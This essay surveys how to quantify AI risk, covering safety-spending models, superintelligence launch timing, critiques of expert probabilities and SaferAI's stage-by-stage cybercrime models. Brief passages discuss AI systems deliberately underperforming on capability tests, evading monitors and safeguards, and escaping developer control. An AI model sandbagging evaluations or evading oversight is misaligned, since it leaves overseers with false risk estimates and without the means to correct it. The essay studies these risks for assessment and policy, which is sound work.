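In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones begins his argument with the Covid-19 pandemic, noting that the United States in effect gave up nearly 4% of its output to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Many AI experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

1. **Value of life.** American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. This is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.
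2. **Size of the risk.** At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person.
3. **Effectiveness.** Spending removes only part of the risk, so Jones scales the answer down.

In its simple form, his formula is

share of income spent on safety / share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious value, which gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%, so it would be worth spending nearly 2% of GDP a year.

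His full model lets effectiveness change as spending grows. In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
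|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

More effective spending can lower the best amount to spend, because less money achieves the same reduction in risk. Jones's equation multiplies the risk, the removable share and the value of a life together, so halving any of them has the same effect. The risk matters most because it is the most uncertain. Estimates of the value of a life might differ by a factor of two or three, but estimates of the risk differ by far more. With the other values at their baseline, the equation gives about 41% of GDP a year for a risk of 12% and nothing for a risk of 0.12%. Spending stops being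 worthwhile when the risk is below about 0.24%.

The share of the risk that spending could remove is just as hard to estimate, since nobody has measured how much spending reduces the risk. Jones ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including risks from 0 to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but it was zero in a third of them. The average is not a recommendation, because the best level in each run was calculated as if the government knew the true inputs. The simulations also leave out the possibility that spending makes AI more dangerous. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

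The baseline gives no weight to people not yet born. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley see an advantage in leaving them out. They argue that counting all future generations would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, which a democratic government cannot demand, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

### When to launch superintelligence

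Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks what safety is worth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also counts the lives that AI might save. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, first compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with never building it. He takes people alive today to have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and people died only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now, they would live about another 1,400 years. Launching immediately then raises life expectancy if

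(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows for delay. During each year of waiting, about one person in 40 dies of ordinary causes, but researchers have time to make AI safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. It is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

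(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, this limit is about 19%, and a world that starts with a 50% risk should wait 9.4 years. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the limit is 69%, so the same world should launch at once. These figures give all future years equal weight. With a discount rate of 3%, the best choice in the second case changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years, according to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The advice therefore depends on the pace of safety research and the discount rate as much as on the risk.

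The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's paper alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it counts only people alive today and that most people would not accept a large chance of extinction in exchange for a very long life. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking that risk. Bostrom states openly that he counts only existing people, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. But this restriction matters a great deal, since in Jones's model, counting just one future generation nearly doubles the optimal spending on safety.

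### No reference class and no tested theory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would not let either calculation guide policy. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* starts from the principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster whose probability supports such a restriction must therefore be able to justify that probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to try.

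A forecaster can estimate a probability from past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a somewhat different group might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparable cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

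A forecaster without past cases can use a theory instead. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls with size. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin farming. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

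Only personal judgement remains as a basis for the estimates. In the 2022 tournament, an AI expert at the upper quartile put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12%, at least a hundred times the estimate of a superforecaster at the lower quartile. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting.

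They do not object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events, and they think forecasts of AI's abilities or economic effects can be useful. They worry that officials turn a vague fear into a precise number and then back into a vague fear. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of disaster at only 15%.

### Why a track record says little about rare events

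A forecaster with no theory might still ask people to trust a good record. But the usual way of scoring forecasts hardly penalises someone who exaggerates a small risk. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

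p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the forecast. If the true chance is 0.1% and someone says 1%, the term is 0.009², or about 0.00008. If the true chance is 70% and someone says 60%, the term is 0.01, more than 120 times as large. Someone who exaggerates every rare danger tenfold can therefore still have the best overall record if she does slightly better on ordinary questions.

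Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell the two apart reliably by Brier score. It would take about 100 million with the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

These figures overstate the difficulty because they are based on two people answering different questions, very few of which concern rare events. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and is right, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens, as with the 300 reactor-years without a core melt. If none happened, that would be good evidence that her probabilities were too high. But the 300 events would be ones such as bank failures and volcanic eruptions, and nobody knows whether skill at forecasting those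 carries over to superintelligence. The lack of comparable cases is therefore a stronger objection than the scoring rule.

The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts 0% on something that happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages unsure forecasters to report the high end of their range. But by their own account of the mathematics, the best report is the average of the range. If someone thinks 0.01% and 10% are equally plausible, the average is about 5%. A cost-benefit calculation needs this average, even though it may look inflated.

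### The case for stating a number

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it.

A government that refuses to state a number still implicitly acts on one, as defenders of an explicit carbon price have argued. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises the demand for evidence before regulation, citing SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it addressed future harms that nobody had yet observed. Waiting for a harm to appear makes sense if the harm would be small or reversible. For an extinction risk, waiting makes sense only if the risk is low or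 the proposed rule is bad.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for a ban than for a research grant, but it applies less to Jones's conclusion, which is about spending.

Stated probabilities are also easier to correct. Suppose one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 10%. The first also gives a 2% chance that, within two years, an AI system will escape its developer's control for a month, and the second gives a 40% chance. A minister who trusts the first expert nine times as much as the second starts with an average risk of catastrophe of 1.1%. If the escape happens, the second expert's credibility rises twentyfold relative to the first's, and the minister's estimate rises to about 7%. If it does not, her estimate falls to about 0.7%. She could not have made either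 adjustment if the experts had said only "unlikely" and "worrying". But questions this informative are rare, as the concerned and sceptical forecasters found when they looked for some together.

### A threshold, and how it fails

A government may not need to know the risk exactly, only whether it is high enough to justify a particular policy. Suppose the United States could cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth with a testing programme that costs $34 billion. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Leaving aside discounting and everyone outside the country, the programme is worthwhile if

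risk × 0.1 × $3,400 trillion > $34 billion,

which means if the risk is above 0.01%. The tournament's median estimates, 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from AI experts, are both well above that, so both groups should support the programme. A government that rejects it on grounds of cost is acting as if the risk were below 1 in 10,000. If the programme cost $3.4 trillion, the threshold would be 1%, and the disagreement between the groups would matter.

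The calculation assumes that the programme works, but the programme might instead push development towards less careful companies or countries and raise the risk by a tenth. The table shows how the threshold for the $34 billion programme changes as that outcome becomes more likely.

| Chance that the programme backfires | Average cut in the risk | Risk needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.01% |
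| 25% | 5% | 0.02% |
| 40% | 2% | 0.05% |
| 49% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0% | No risk is high enough |

At 49%, the superforecasters' median no longer justifies the programme, though the AI experts' median still does. At 50% the threshold disappears. Above 50%, a higher risk of extinction makes the programme look worse, because it then does more harm on average. A high risk of extinction could therefore lead one person to support the programme and another to oppose it. More forecasts of the overall risk would not settle their disagreement, because they disagree about what the programme would do.

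Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed that an estimate of extinction risk usually includes a guess about how people will respond to the danger. If a large asteroid were heading for Earth, the chance of extinction might be small because people would probably try to deflect it. It would be absurd to cancel the deflection mission because the chance was small. Similarly, a forecaster may give AI a low risk because she expects governments to regulate it, and a minister who takes her estimate as a reason not to regulate has misunderstood it. To compare policies, the minister needs two forecasts, one with the policy and one without.

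### Measures that help on most views of AI

If neither the risk nor a policy's effect is known, a government can look for measures that do some good whichever view of AI is correct. Planners on the Colorado River similarly look for reservoir rules that work across a range of possible river flows. Narayanan and Kapoor take this approach to AI in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and to remain under human control, but they want policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if they are wrong.

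They call their approach resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from shocks wherever they come from. It includes funding research on risks, hiring technical experts into government, requiring developers to report serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI, for example by requiring licences or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

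| Measure | If AI stays under human control | If superintelligence might escape control |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, whistleblower protection | Helps | Helps |
| Better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics | Helps | Helps, but may fall far short |
| Open release of powerful models | Spreads power and aids defenders | May put dangerous systems beyond recall |
| Licences for a few developers | Concentrates power, creates single points of failure | May make systems easier to contain |
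| Pause in development | Delays benefits | Gains time for safety work, if it holds |

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the effect of open models depends on which view of AI is right. They would still cautiously promote open models for now, while preparing to change course. Unlike incident reporting, this policy depends on their own view being right.

In May 2026 they set out more specific proposals in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They expect restrictions to gain a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They would use the time to help schools, hospitals and power grids find their security flaws with AI, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic biological materials. They admit that governments have neglected such work. It requires legislation, money and cooperation among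 many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a handful of companies by order.

People can support these measures for opposite reasons. *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but says their policy conclusions may be correct, because such an unusual technology makes it more urgent to strengthen defences. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues for resilience as part of a strategy for competing in AI.

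### Whether to pause

Measures with broad support may not be sufficient. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) thinks that human extinction could be more likely than not, and that resilience would be meaningless if it happened. He wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI, and does not think other measures can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. For someone with his beliefs, a government that adopts only the uncontroversial measures is letting development continue, which is the most dangerous choice available.

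Neither pausing nor continuing is robust across all views. If the risk is high and a pause would hold, continuing could kill everyone. If the risk is low and AI would soon cure major diseases, a pause could also lead to many deaths, since Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day. Choosing the option that most views support does not help, because the result would depend on how many views the analyst listed on each side.

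The type of pause also matters. Bostrom thinks a leading company could safely use up its lead on extra precautions, but current leads are only a few months. A government could impose a longer pause, though it might exempt military projects or drive the work abroad. An international ban with inspections would do more to prevent both, but would be the most likely to become permanent. If chips and algorithms kept improving during any of these pauses, AI might advance more suddenly afterwards.

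A government that is unsure could prepare to pause without pausing yet. *Radical Optionality* argues for building the institutions to govern very powerful AI now, because nobody knows what such AI will be able to do and the government will need to oversee it in any case. Bostrom would move quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible, then pause briefly to test the system before full use. In one version of his model, safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year for five years before that point. In that version, basing the launch date on test results lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%.

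Those gains depend on officials who will delay a launch when a system fails a test. The tests in the model are also crude, since a system with a 10% risk of catastrophe passes each one 90% of the time and a system with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. The safer system passes all five of five tests 59% of the time, and the more dangerous one 33%. A government that would accept a 10% risk but not a 20% one could not tell from five passes which system it had.

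## Step-by-step models of harm from AI misuse

A safety test, like those in Bostrom's model, can show what an AI system can do, but not how much harm would follow if criminals got hold of it. Some researchers now estimate that harm for one kind of attack at a time, using event trees like those of the reactor engineers, instead of putting a single probability on catastrophe. The research organisation SaferAI published a detailed method for this in December 2025 and applied it to cybercrime.

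### From one attack to a yearly loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, work in six steps.

1. **Choose scenarios.** A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Standard lists of each give 560 combinations for cybercrime, so the team keeps those that are common, realistic and likely to change with AI.
2. **Split each scenario** into parts that an expert can estimate.
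3. **Estimate the harm without AI**, from past incidents and surveys.
4. **Choose benchmarks**, standard tests whose scores indicate how much an AI system could help with each part.
5. **Ask experts** how each number would change if attackers had an AI system that could pass tests up to a given difficulty.
6. **Combine the answers** by Monte Carlo simulation.

For cybercrime, the parts fit together as

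yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success.

The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), works through ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. It assumes that without AI, 10 criminal groups would each make 200 attempts a year. Each attempt must pass several stages, from breaking in to locking the files, and multiplying the chances of passing each stage gives a 6.4% chance of success. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. The yearly loss is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million.

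Because the probabilities of success at each stage multiply, modest help at every stage compounds. If an attack has nine stages and each has a 74% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 7% of the time. Raising the chance to 80% per stage increases that to about 13%. Halving the chance of success at any single stage halves the expected loss, so defenders can look for the stage where that is easiest.

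The team checked the baseline in two ways. It calculated that the baseline implied a ransom income of about $210,000 a year per gang member before costs, which it found plausible. It also secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. The second check is mildly reassuring, although it tested only one reviewer.

### Nine scenarios and their ranges

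The cyber study covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one, the ransomware scenario above. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make about 50 estimates, giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a confidence level for each. They answered alone, discussed their reasons in a session led by superforecasters, and then answered again.

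For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by giving the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional profiles and asking it the same kind of question under each. The table shows the simulated experts' answers for ransomware attacks on small firms by attackers using the best AI of late 2025.

| | Without AI | With AI, most likely | With AI, 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
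| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 4–58 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 215 | 71–588 |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.65m | $0.70m | $0.28m–$1.8m |
| Ransom, if the victim pays | $0.55m | $0.63m | $0.19m–$1.1m |
| Total yearly loss | $102m | $103m | $8.8m–$1.75bn |

The top of the range for the total is about 200 times the bottom. The range reflects uncertainty about the average yearly loss and does not include variation from year to year.

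The most likely total with AI is not comparable to the baseline, so their similarity doesn't show that AI makes no difference. The baseline multiplies best guesses, while the figure with AI is the peak of a simulated distribution. Multiplying the most likely values with AI at each stage gives a loss of about $260 million, two and a half times the baseline. The simulated peak is lower because several ranges extend far below the most likely value. For breaking in, the most likely chance is 66% but the range runs from 18% to 93%, and one low draw is enough to shrink the whole product. Froolow's simulated forecasts of AI catastrophe were mostly low for the same reason. Murray and colleagues avoid one of Froolow's problems by taking all the inputs for each run from a single expert, so no run mixes different experts' views.

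Across the nine scenarios, current AI raised the expected loss in seven, and most of all in phishing by amateurs. It lowered the expected loss in state espionage and in ransomware against large firms. One reason was that the simulated experts thought current AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. The other was a flaw in the estimates. The simulation calculates the average of a quantity such as the ransom as

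(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the baseline has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a highest value of 15, with a weighted average of 4. A simulated expert who thinks AI helps might raise the most likely value to 2.5 but give a narrow range of 1.5 to 3.5. The weighted average then falls to 2.5, although the expert meant to report an increase. Murray and colleagues noticed that the simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow in this way.

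They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and suggest using the results for comparisons, such as which risks to tackle first. Comparisons are often safer, as they were for reactors, but narrow ranges can turn an increase into a decrease, so the direction of a result also needs checking.

### How far the experts disagreed

The human and simulated experts can be compared only on ransomware against small firms. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps also multiply, and the human experts expected a much larger rise in total losses, in places more than ten times as large. The range in the table therefore leaves out much of the real disagreement, and nobody knows what human experts would have said about the other eight scenarios.

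The human experts' answers also had faults. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value with AI that was only a third of the value without it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The experts disagreed more about quantities as the hypothetical AI became more capable, so the estimates are weakest for the most capable systems, which matter most.

The study also assumes that every attacker has full use of the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders do not respond. Both assumptions raise the estimated losses. Using simulated experts, who were more cautious than the human ones, probably lowers the estimates. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

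### From a test score to a real attack

The cyber study relies on two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The experts judged, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to complete a given stage if a particular puzzle was the hardest its AI could solve.

The benchmarks are only remotely connected to some parts of an attack. The team used scores on puzzles that include code-breaking as evidence about the size of ransom payments, and conceded that the two might be unrelated. Neither benchmark tests how well AI can deceive people, which is central to phishing. The scenario with the largest rise in losses therefore had some of the least relevant evidence.

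In an online discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a critic suggested asking experts directly about the outcome of interest. Krys, a co-author of the cyber study, agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the method's main limitation, and said some experts had found the tasks irrelevant to the stage they were judging. The team is working on adding other evidence, such as incident records and more realistic tests.

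For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, the research group GovAI asked experts about programs that spread by themselves from one computer to another. When the experts assumed that AI that could help create worms would become widely available, their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and the expected damage from worms rose two- to fivefold. The experts still disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would reduce the risk most.

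Asking experts directly about attacks avoids the doubtful inference from solving puzzles to carrying out attacks, but someone has to consult the experts again whenever a more capable system appears. With SaferAI's method, an analyst only has to enter the new system's scores. Its stage-by-stage estimates also show which stage of the attack AI changes most, which a single question about worms would not.

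SaferAI's method also depends on tests that reveal a system's full ability. If testers fail to bring it out, or the system deliberately performs badly, the estimates for all nine scenarios will be too low. Engineers would call this a common-cause failure. Murray and colleagues expect it to outweigh every other uncertainty in a larger set of models.

### Estimates that go out of date

When the team ran its simulations in October 2025, the best AI systems solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% in BountyBench. The experts had also estimated the effect of an AI system that could solve nearly all the tasks in both. With such a system, the simulated experts' range for ransomware against small firms rose to between $30 million and $2.9 billion a year. In principle, the model could therefore account for AI progress until systems solved nearly all the tasks.

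AI can move up that scale quickly. In May 2024, the AI model GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks, less than a quarter of the best score 17 months later. Once AI solves nearly everything in both benchmarks, SaferAI's model can't be used to distinguish a strong system from a much stronger one. The critic in the online discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment* already doubted that benchmark scores were very informative about the potential impact of Mythos Preview, a newer AI model.

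The baseline goes out of date as well. According to a survey the team used, the average ransom payment across firms of all sizes fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025. As more criminals use AI, current figures for attacks without AI will also become harder to find.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts. They generally thought that analysts should update a risk model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable system, and not only on fixed dates. To make this practical, they suggested listing the assumptions behind each number and the evidence for those assumptions. They doubted that the field had enough people and money to keep up.

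### Harms that nobody has listed

SaferAI's choice of scenarios favours attacks that have happened before. An attack that has never occurred has a baseline of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any effect of AI. To get any other estimate, an analyst would have to invent the number of future attackers. Workshop participants therefore thought that many current models give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can be enough to choose between two defences, but not to declare a system safe.

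*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to lengthen the list. The precedent is an American terrorism insurance programme that gives insurers a detailed account of an imaginary attack, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, and asks them to estimate their losses. For AI, one team would regularly write detailed stories of possible catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, would separately estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would then begin again.

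Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies only on past losses counts the first group and misses the other two. Suppose past events cost $200 million a year on average. Writers then describe a new kind of event, and underwriters expect it once in 50 years at a cost of $10 billion. That adds $200 million a year, which doubles the expected loss even though no event of the new kind has happened.

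The process could also reduce fear, because a frightening story may turn out to need so many unlikely steps that the underwriters give it almost no weight. One reason to keep the two teams independent is that a vivid, detailed story can feel more likely than a vague one, even though each extra detail can only make it less likely.

The underwriters would have no record of past claims for AI catastrophes, so their estimates would be expert judgement too. The process also cannot show how many catastrophes nobody has imagined yet. Its main advantage is that it makes someone responsible for looking for them. People can still neglect a listed danger, as they did with tsunamis before Fukushima, but they can at least ask what would protect against it.

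### Combining guarantees with probabilities

Since no list will be complete, a regulator may want some protections that do not depend on estimated probabilities. Touzet and colleagues propose combining fixed requirements with probabilistic models, as nuclear regulators do. AI regulators would set the level of risk society will tolerate and require developers to model their systems' risks. Independent experts would check the models, and regulators would compare the results with that level before certifying a system. For the most severe harms, developers would also have to guarantee that certain events could not happen.

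The guarantees are hard to provide. Reactor engineers assemble a system from parts they understand, but AI developers train theirs on data, so they cannot yet prove how it will behave. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into AI whose safety people can verify. For now, guarantees about a system's surroundings are more realistic. A company can more easily ensure that a system has no connection to a power station's controls than prove that it would never misuse them.

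Probabilistic limits are also difficult to apply to AI misuse. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying for one aircraft. Manufacturers can test individual parts to support a claim that an aircraft meets this limit. If an AI regulator set a limit of $500 million a year for ransomware losses among small firms, SaferAI's most likely estimate would be below the limit but the top of its range would be above it, so the regulator would have to decide in advance which figure to use.

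### Loss of control

A loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it, is even harder to model. Modelers have no baseline without AI to compare it with, because it could not happen without AI. They also have no past cases from which to estimate how often each step occurs. SaferAI intends its method to cover loss of control too, but has tested it in depth only on cybercrime.

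For cyberattacks, analysts can start from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers have done. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for loss of control, so two teams may split the same scenario into different steps, making their results hard to compare. Analysts also have to estimate what the AI system would try to do, as well as what it is able to do. This differs from misuse, where a thief with a better tool still wants to steal, and a hacking benchmark does not measure what an AI system would try to do.

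Simulated experts are an especially awkward substitute here because an AI model would be estimating the danger from systems like itself, and information about the purpose of the exercise might skew its answers. Because human experts are scarce, Jackson and colleagues do not rule out using such estimates, but they want people to oversee and check them.

Adding detail to a model may not help, because each new input may be related to all the others. Five inputs form 10 pairs, and ten inputs form 45. Most current models leave out these relationships, even though a system that is good at evading one safeguard is probably good at evading others. Because there is so little evidence, workshop participants doubted that complicated models were worth building. Many preferred several simple models with different assumptions. If these models give different estimates of the risk but the same safeguard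 ranks first in all of them, a developer has a reason to start with that safeguard.

Researchers can check parts of a misuse model by experiment, for instance by giving novices a hacking task with and without AI and comparing the results. They can also test single steps towards a loss of control, such as whether a system can evade a monitor. But they cannot safely test whether people could regain control after a real failure, the question on which Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed most widely.

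### What rules and companies ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the most direct request for such models. Under its Measure 3.3, signatories that provide the most advanced systems are to model systemic risks, including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and Jackson and colleagues find no agreement among experts on what they are. A company could therefore submit a much simpler model than SaferAI's and still argue that it had complied.

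Two American states have related laws. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI to assess catastrophic risks and publish their assessments. The law covers the risk that their AI contributes to an event that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish plans for preventing severe harms and to report serious safety incidents.

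SaferAI's ransomware figures could not be used to answer California's question, even though their range extends above $1 billion. They are totals for many attacks in a year, each costing under $1 million on average, while the law applies to single disasters. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates rare, extreme losses, and recommend modelling those separately.

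Sixteen AI developers made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published their own safety policies. These policies mostly set thresholds for what a system can do, and a system that crosses one must, for example, have stronger safeguards before release. Such a threshold can trigger precautions without an estimate of losses, but it does not measure how much harm the precautions prevent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, goes a little further by advising companies to write detailed attack scenarios and identify the stages where AI would help an attacker most.

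Companies that want to set a harm threshold also need to know how much harm already occurs. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* asks whether a 10% rise in cybercrime should be enough to require action. That rise would add $20 billion a year if cybercrime now costs $200 billion, but $80 billion if it costs $800 billion.

Jackson and colleagues give no example of a company or government that released, restricted or withheld an AI system because of a full quantitative model of this kind. Participants at their workshop wanted risk models to be audited by bodies that had not helped build them. They also wanted legal protection for developers who disclose a danger before they have a remedy. Without these changes, a company that must publish its estimate has an incentive to choose the scenarios and experts that make its system look safe.
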